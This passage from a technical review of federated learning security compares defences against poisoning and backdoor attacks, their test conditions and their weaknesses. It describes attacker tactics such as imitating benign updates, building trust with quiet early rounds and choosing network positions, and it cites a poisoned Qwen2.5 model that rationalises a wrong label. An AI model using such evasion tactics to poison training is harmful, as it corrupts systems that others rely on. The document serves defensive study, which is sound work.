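An ordinary encrypted connection between each client and the server would stop an outsider from reading the models they exchange. The 2023 and 2024 papers both argue that attackers have sometimes deciphered encrypted data. In support, Li, Yuan and colleagues cite work on weaknesses in the use of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Those weaknesses affect particular set-ups and do not let a nearby radio receiver read encrypted uploads in general. If the encryption is not broken, the attacker has to break into other clients or the server to get benign models.

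Losing access to individual models would weaken the graph attacks most. In the 2023 tests, average accuracy fell by a further 11% to 16% as the number of clients the attacker could overhear rose from 3 to 25. The 2024 version can work from a single overheard model, but less effectively. Encryption does not hide the average, because every client receives the global model. An attacker that knows its own weight in the average can subtract its contribution and recover the average benign update of the previous round. Attacks like "A Little Is Enough" could combine that average with an estimate of the spread from the attacker's own clients.

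Records of earlier rounds give the server more to compare, but attackers can prepare for this. Cai and colleagues describe the quiet early rounds of their July 2025 attack as a way to build trust. The defence they describe keeps no trust scores, so the test does not show that this helped. It might help against G²uardFL, which keeps benign scores, because a client that behaves well for several rounds starts its attack with a better score. But the change in behaviour could make the attacker easier to detect for a defence that looks for such changes, such as FLDetector.

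A server can also examine what a model does. As future work, Cai and colleagues propose training an autoencoder on heatmaps from benign models so that it can flag unusual ones. Each heatmap would show which parts of an input influenced a client's model. They also propose using graph neural networks to find suspicious groups of clients. The heatmap method needs suitable inputs and a set of models known to be benign, and a backdoored model might produce normal heatmaps for inputs that lack the trigger.

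They suggest more generally that models should justify their predictions, but written explanations would be a poor way to do this. In one example from the 2026 paper, a poisoned Qwen2.5 model classified a story about petrol prices and Walmart's sales as world news, then argued fluently that the story concerned global economic issues.

Measured accuracy is harder to fake. A server with some correctly labelled articles would quickly notice a model whose accuracy swings between 25% and 70%, even if every update looked normal. It could then return to an earlier model and test the clients' updates one at a time. Checking accuracy works best against attacks that lower general accuracy, since the server's examples probably lack a backdoor's trigger.

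### How much damage close imitation allows

A limit on distance also limits damage. Let $b$ be the average of the benign models, $a$ the average of the malicious ones and $p$ the attackers' share of the total weight, so that the global model is $g=(1-p)b+pa$. If the server accepts only models within a distance $d$ of $g$, the attackers can move the global model by at most

$$\|g-b\|=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\|a-g\|\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

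One attacker among six equally weighted clients can move the global model by $0.2d$, and two among seven by $0.4d$. If attackers have 1% of the weight, the limit is about $0.01d$. An attacker that claims to hold as much data as everyone else combined can move the model by the full $d$. The attacker also looks less suspicious, because the average has moved towards it. A server that uses this test should therefore cap the amounts of data that clients claim or, as FLAME does, ignore them.

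The formula also shows that attackers can do more harm undetected when clients differ more from one another. To avoid rejecting benign clients, the server has to set $d$ to about $\sqrt V$ or more. Honest training moves the model by about $\sqrt S$ per round, where $S$ is the squared length of the shared signal. With $d=\sqrt V$, two attackers among seven clients could cancel at most about a fifth of that progress if the expected cosine between benign updates is 0.8. If it is below about 0.14, they could cancel all of it. Charles and colleagues found that real users' updates were almost orthogonal, which puts the cosine well below 0.14. In a large federation, though, the attackers' share of the weight would probably be much smaller.

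The 2024 tests show the same trade-off between stealth and damage. An attack that sent random noise lowered accuracy more than the graph attack did, but its updates were much farther from the global model.

Small pushes can still add up over many rounds, to a total that depends on how strongly honest training corrects them. If honest training removes half of any displacement in each round, repeated pushes of length $c$ settle at a total of $2c$. If it removes only 1%, they can reach $100c$. Correction is weak where honest data barely constrain the model's behaviour, for example on inputs with a rare trigger. A limit on distance therefore protects ordinary accuracy better than it protects against an attacker who builds up a backdoor gradually.

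## Whether the tests match real deployments

An attacker with 1% of the weight in the average can do far less damage than one with 30%, even if the server detects neither. Most published tests give attackers a share closer to 30%. They also let the server compare every client in every round and read every update in full, which large deployments often don't allow.

### The conditions of the tests

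The table lists the test conditions used by the designers of six defences. The last column counts the attacks built specifically to evade that row's defence.

| Defence | Clients | Malicious share | Clients per round | Data | Purpose-built attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G²uardFL | 200 | 25% (0–55% in one test) | 10, drawn at random | Images and text, IID and $\alpha$ = 0.05–10 | 3 |
| FedCut | 100 | 10–30% | all | Images, IID and $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.5 | none |
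| FedGraph | 10 | 40% (10–30% in one test) | all | Instructions and film reviews, $\alpha$ = 0.9, also 0.1 to IID | none |
| ProDiGy | 10–100 | 10–30% | all | Images, IID, $\alpha$ = 0.1 and real writers | none |
| HMP-GAE | 7 | 29% | all | News and questions sorted by topic | attack not named |
| GShield | 50 | 5–25% | all | Network traffic and images, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | none |

The tests also differ in length, from 20 rounds for FedGraph and 50 for HMP-GAE to as many as 600 for G²uardFL and 2,000 for ProDiGy. They have so little in common that their results cannot be used to rank the six defences. None of the tests covered more than 200 clients or a share of malicious clients between zero and 5%, and only G²uardFL's sampled clients each round.

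Evidence on adaptive attackers is equally limited. Ergisi and colleagues assume that attackers know ProDiGy's rule and every honest update, but they ran only standard attacks, which do not use the rule. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could evade FedGraph only by controlling fewer clients or poisoning less data, either of which would weaken the attack. They did not build an attack that makes colluders' updates differ from one another.

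Yu and colleagues tested G²uardFL against three attacks. In the first, each malicious client poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data. In the second, malicious clients added noise to their models. In the third, they attacked only half of the times the server selected them, to distort the record of their past behaviour. None of the attacks succeeded on more than 4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. But none of the attackers tuned an update to reproduce honest clients' features and edges, as an attacker with a graph autoencoder would try to do.

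In G²uardFL's tests, Yu and colleagues also came closest to a real deployment by letting 5% to 15% of the clients leave or join during training. The attack still succeeded less than 2% of the time. However, the attacks began only after the model had converged, and Yu and colleagues suggest switching the defence on only then, because it slightly lowers accuracy when it runs from the start. A deployed system that followed this suggestion would have no protection while it learns, and would have to rely on the defence to remove any backdoor planted during that time.

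### Tests by other researchers

Li, Ngai and Voigt compared eight aggregation rules under five attacks, using the same settings for all. No rule worked in every case. With non-IID data, all eight lost a lot of accuracy, and some failed even with no attacker present. The comparison is not fully independent, since one of the eight rules is their own. It also includes none of the six defences in the table.

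Designers of new defences also test older ones, usually to show that their own does better. Yu and colleagues compared G²uardFL with nine other defences, and the table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for some of them. They used the 3DFed attack on the two image datasets. On the two text datasets, they used an attack that keeps the malicious model near the global model and then enlarges the update to cancel out the honest ones.

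| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sentiment-140 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.2 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 87.2 | 42.3 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| FoolsGold | 20.7 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.4 | 50.3 | 100 | 100 |
| RFA | 12.3 | 19.5 | 100 | 100 |
| G²uardFL | 10.0 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 0 |

G²uardFL's designers ran the test, so its lead is to be expected, but they had no obvious reason to favour one rival over another. FoolsGold nearly stopped the attack on MNIST, but against the same attack on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than no defence. FLAME, which had reduced a different attack's success to zero in its designers' tests, failed on three of the four datasets. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on another.

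Next-word prediction on Reddit is the closest of the four tasks to what Google's keyboard does, and most defences failed completely on it. Yu and colleagues suggest that honest clients rarely have sentences like the backdoored ones, so their training doesn't overwrite the backdoor. However, a quarter of the clients were malicious, which would be an extraordinarily high share in a keyboard deployment.

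### Attacker shares in production

Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose FEMNIST measurements appear in the first section, argued that realistic shares of compromised clients are at most about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In a system with a billion phones, an attacker would have to break into and keep control of 100,000 phones to reach 0.01%. They concluded that production systems are highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation.

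The main reply, given in the first section, is that an attacker can inject simulated clients instead of hacking phones. The share of malicious clients then depends on how hard it is to register a client, so the dispute is partly about access control, and comparing clients' updates can't settle that part.

The figures for phones also do not apply to small federations. Chen and colleagues expect federations that fine-tune language models to consist of a few dozen to a few hundred institutions, such as companies and research laboratories. In a federation of ten, one malicious member is 10% of the total, so a rate of 0.01% cannot occur. FedGraph's main test corresponds to four dishonest or compromised institutions out of ten. That is possible, but one malicious institution would be a more natural starting point, and FedGraph performs worst in that case.

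The number of clients also limits which methods a server can practically run. Comparing every pair of clients takes about 1,200 comparisons for 50 clients and about 500,000 for 1,000. With 50 clients, Chen and colleagues measured 3.78 seconds per round for FedGraph and 3.15 for plain averaging, an overhead of 20%, but elsewhere in the paper they estimate 2% to 3% for 50 clients and 30% to 40% for 1,000. If the extra 0.64 seconds grew in proportion to the number of pairs, the overhead for 1,000 clients would be more than four minutes per round, unless the server did the comparisons in parallel.

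Gu and colleagues trained a network with FedCut and 100 clients in three hours, which they consider reasonable for a group of institutions. For systems with millions of devices, they propose a faster, approximate way to find the eigenvectors but leave it to future work. This method would still have to compare clients in pairs. Large systems avoid much of this computation by sampling a small number of clients each round, but sampling creates a different problem.

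### Drawing a sample each round

A benign majority in the population does not guarantee one in the sample. If a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, the probability that six or more are malicious is

$$P=\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

For $p=0.2$ this is about 0.6%, and for $p=0.4$ about 17%. Krum's stricter limit allows only three malicious clients among ten.

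| Malicious share of population | Six or more of ten malicious | Four or more of ten malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 40% | 17% | 62% |

At a rate of 0.6%, a run of 600 rounds would contain about four rounds with a malicious majority on average, and the chance of avoiding them altogether is about 2%. One such round may be enough to plant a lasting backdoor. Larger samples reduce the risk quickly. At $p=0.4$, sampling 100 clients per round instead of ten lowers the probability of a malicious majority from 17% to under 2%.

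Sampling also causes problems for rules that need to know the number of attackers. At $p=0.2$, a server that draws ten clients would set $f=2$, but exactly two are malicious in only 30% of rounds. In another 27% there is just one, so there are no identical malicious updates for ProDiGy to penalise.

Yu and colleagues blame sampling for FLAME's poor results in their tests, since FLAME accepts the attackers whenever they form the majority. That can explain only a small part of the results, because attackers were the majority in only about one round in 60, whereas FLAME missed 47% of the malicious clients on CIFAR-10. Only 32% of the clients it flagged were malicious, not much better than the 25% expected from random flagging. The few rounds with an attacker majority could still have planted the backdoor, but FLAME must also have been failing in the other rounds.

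Li, Ngai and Voigt avoided this problem by having every client participate in every round. Chen and colleagues did the same so that only the defence could exclude an update. Both had good reasons to do this in an experiment, but a server with millions of clients has to sample them.

### When attackers are rare

If attackers are as rare in production as Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, a malicious majority will practically never occur, and false alarms become the larger problem. With a malicious share $\pi$, the share of flagged clients that really are malicious is

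$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

If FedGraph kept its detection rate of 95.5% and false alarm rate of 2.33% with 10,000 clients, ten of them malicious (0.1%), the server would flag nine or ten malicious clients and about 233 honest ones. About 4% of the flagged clients would then be malicious, or 0.4% if the malicious share were 0.01%. In a CIFAR-10 test where a quarter of all clients were malicious, 93% of the clients G²uardFL flagged were malicious. If its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, that would fall to about 4% at a malicious share of 0.1%.

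Even these figures are probably too favourable, because FedGraph's rates did not hold for smaller shares in its own tests. The table pools Chen and colleagues' results for the five triggers.

| Malicious clients out of ten | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged clients that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 11.6% | 24% |
| 2 | 85% | 7.0% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 6.3% | 82% |
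| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 96% |

If the rates measured with four attackers had held with one, 82% of flagged clients would have been malicious, but the actual figure was 24%. The reported percentages are consistent with runs of ten rounds, so the detection rate for a single attacker appears to rest on only 50 decisions, 16 of them correct. The drop is still too large to be chance, and it is consistent with FedGraph's reliance on groups. When 0.1% of the client population is malicious, a sample of ten contains an attacker in only about 1% of rounds, and those rounds nearly always have just one.

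False alarms do far more harm if the server permanently bans flagged clients than if it leaves out their updates for one round. If each honest client had a 2.3% chance of being flagged in each round, independently of other rounds, about half would be flagged at least once in 30 rounds of participation. A server that wants to ban clients therefore needs evidence from several rounds, or a second test that makes different errors.

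Tests without an attacker would directly measure how much accuracy is lost when a defence excludes unusual benign clients. Yu and colleagues ran one for G²uardFL, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 85.7% to 85.1%. But the clients in that test had IID data, so there were no unusual clients to exclude.

### Secure aggregation

All of these defences need to read each client's update. Many federated systems are designed to prevent this, because an update can reveal the client's training data. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a server uses a client's gradient to reconstruct its training images almost pixel by pixel.

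Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 7, and their secret numbers are 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. They send:

- A: $3+10+4=17$
- B: $5-10+6=1$
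- C: $7-4-6=-3$

The total is 15, the same as $3+5+7$, because every secret number cancels. Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so that a masked update looks completely random. They also need a way to recover when a client disconnects and leaves its masks uncancelled.

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. It can compute their average, but not the length of any one update or the distance or cosine between two. It therefore cannot build a similarity graph, fit a distribution to the updates, record what each client sent or clip an update that is too long. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that FedCut and many similar methods need access to individual updates, and they leave combining FedCut with encryption to future work. Secure aggregation does make one kind of attack harder, because an attacker who breaks into the server can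 no longer copy the benign models there.

One way to have both is to split each update among several servers. A client with the update 7 could send 12 to one server and −5 to another, and neither server could work out the 7 from its own number. Each server can add shares on its own, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers. Computing the cosine between two updates takes one multiplication per parameter, for every pair of clients, and these multiplications account for most of the overhead. FLAME has a version for two servers that follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from it.

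MUDGUARD, which gives each cluster of clients its own model, uses more than two servers and tolerates cheating by fewer than half of them. Wang and colleagues measured the resources needed for one round of training ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10.

| | Time per round | Data sent per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 24 s | 758 MB |
| MUDGUARD, first version | 95 s | 16,331 MB |
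| MUDGUARD, optimised | 48 s | 5,909 MB |

The optimised version takes twice as long as ordinary training and sends almost eight times as much data. A group of hospitals could probably handle this, but phones on mobile connections could not. The servers must belong to parties that will not pool their shares, so a company that runs all of them offers its users no real protection.

Clustering creates its own privacy problem. If MUDGUARD places one honest client in a cluster of attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the cluster's average to recover the honest client's update. An attacker can also behave honestly for a while to be placed with honest clients and study their average. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the averages to hide individual contributions.

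EIFFeL, another system that Wang and colleagues describe, turns an existing defence into a calculation that can check hidden updates before the server adds them up. This suits rules that look at one update at a time, such as a limit on the update's length. Rules that compare every pair of updates are much harder to fit into this scheme.

A less demanding compromise would be to reveal only the sums of small random groups of updates and compare those, much as bucketing does. With groups of ten, about 65% of the groups would contain an attacker if 10% of clients were malicious, but only about 1% would if 0.1% were. The method therefore suits large systems where attackers are rare. Summing also dilutes a malicious update, so the server would mainly catch very large ones.

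### Learning without a server

Decentralised federated learning has no server. Each client, or node, trains its own model, sends it to a few neighbours in a fixed network and averages the models it receives with its own. No node receives every model, so each can compare only those of its neighbours. The graph here shows which nodes exchange models, not how similar their models are.

An overall benign majority then does not guarantee protection for any particular node. If 20% of nodes are malicious and their positions are random, a node with four neighbours has a 2.7% chance of having three or more malicious ones. In a network of 100 such nodes, that would affect about three. An attacker that can choose its positions could surround a specific node.

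Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, study this choice. They found that earlier researchers had placed malicious nodes at random, by ad hoc rules or, in one case, simply at the end of the list of nodes. Their own measure adds up how much weight honest nodes give to malicious ones, directly and through others, over $T$ rounds:

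$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\sum_{k\in\mathcal B}(W^t)_{ik}$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest nodes, $\mathcal B$ is the set of malicious nodes and $W$ is the matrix of averaging weights. The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight of node $k$'s model in node $i$'s model after $t$ rounds of averaging.

In a line of five nodes where neighbours give one another a weight of one third, $\Phi$ after two rounds is 0.33 for an attacker in the middle and 0.19 for one at the end. The gap stops growing in later rounds because repeated averaging spreads every node's influence evenly, so $\Phi$ rises by about 0.2 per round for either attacker. Position therefore matters most when training is short compared with the time a model takes to cross the network. It doesn't matter with a central server, because every accepted update reaches every node in one round.

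Gabrielli and Tolomei tested attacker placements chosen by this measure on six kinds of network, with backdoors and with attacks on general accuracy. The placements consistently made attacks more damaging, even when honest nodes used robust averaging, which the formula does not account for. A defence can therefore look strong in a test only because the attackers were badly placed. The attacker in their study knows the whole network and can take over any node, so the results describe a worse case than is typical.

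The formula also assumes that honest training never removes any poison. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, borrow a model from epidemiology that includes such recovery. If $s$ lists the strength of the backdoor at every node, then

$$s(t+1)=(I-\Lambda)\,W\,s(t)+u$$

Averaging spreads the backdoor through $W$, and malicious nodes add $u$. Local training at honest nodes removes a share $\lambda$ of the backdoor each round, given by the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$. In this model, however long training lasts, the backdoor weakens with distance from the attacker and stays strongest among the attacker's direct neighbours. With $\lambda=0.2$, the upper limit on its strength falls by 20% with each step away from the attacker, and averaging dilutes it further.

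Measurements also show that a backdoor is weaker farther from the attacker, but it can still spread widely. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (*Your Neighbors Know*, 2026) put one attacker in a network of 16 nodes trained on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. Without a defence, the backdoor eventually worked on more than 80% of triggered images at the attacker's direct neighbours, and on more than 60% on average across all honest nodes.

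Pan and Tang's defence lets only some nodes audit, and places them at hubs and bottlenecks, where most models pass through. The auditors feed private random inputs to the models they receive and look for unstable or extreme responses. An attacker that knows the rules of a similarity test can tune its update to pass, but it can't do the same for inputs it hasn't seen. The placement is the weak point because hubs are also attractive targets, and an attacker that takes one over removes an auditor and gains a well-connected node.

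Biswas and colleagues make use of something that nodes have and servers usually lack, which is trustworthy data of their own. In their defence, ARGUS, a node tests each model it receives in two steps:

1. For every class, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign its own images to that class. If a patch works too well, the model is suspicious.
2. It asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a patch too, and compares their patches with its own. It rejects the model if at least $\kappa$ of them found a similar one.

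The first step alone produces many false alarms, because a model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class even without a backdoor. But the patches behind those false alarms depend on the searching node's data, so they look random and differ between nodes, whereas nodes searching a backdoored model all find roughly the same trigger. Similarity-based defences lack this kind of second test. Three hospitals with similar patients may send nearly identical models, but their neighbours would not keep finding the same hidden trigger in them. ARGUS also excludes a sender permanently only after repeated confirmed rejections, so a single false alarm is not enough to remove an honest node.

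In tests on three image datasets, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7% and kept accuracy within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities. Its advantage over rival defences grew as the data became more uneven. But ARGUS is built to find small patches in images, and its trigger search would not reveal an attack that only lowers general accuracy.

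ARGUS also depends on who a node's neighbours are. Malicious neighbours can deny having found a trigger, so every node needs at least $\kappa+1$ honest ones. They can also try to frame an honest node by confirming a false alarm, so $\kappa$ must exceed the expected number of attackers. Honest neighbours must therefore outnumber the expected attackers around every node. This is another benign-majority assumption, and it is harder to guarantee against an attacker that chooses its positions.
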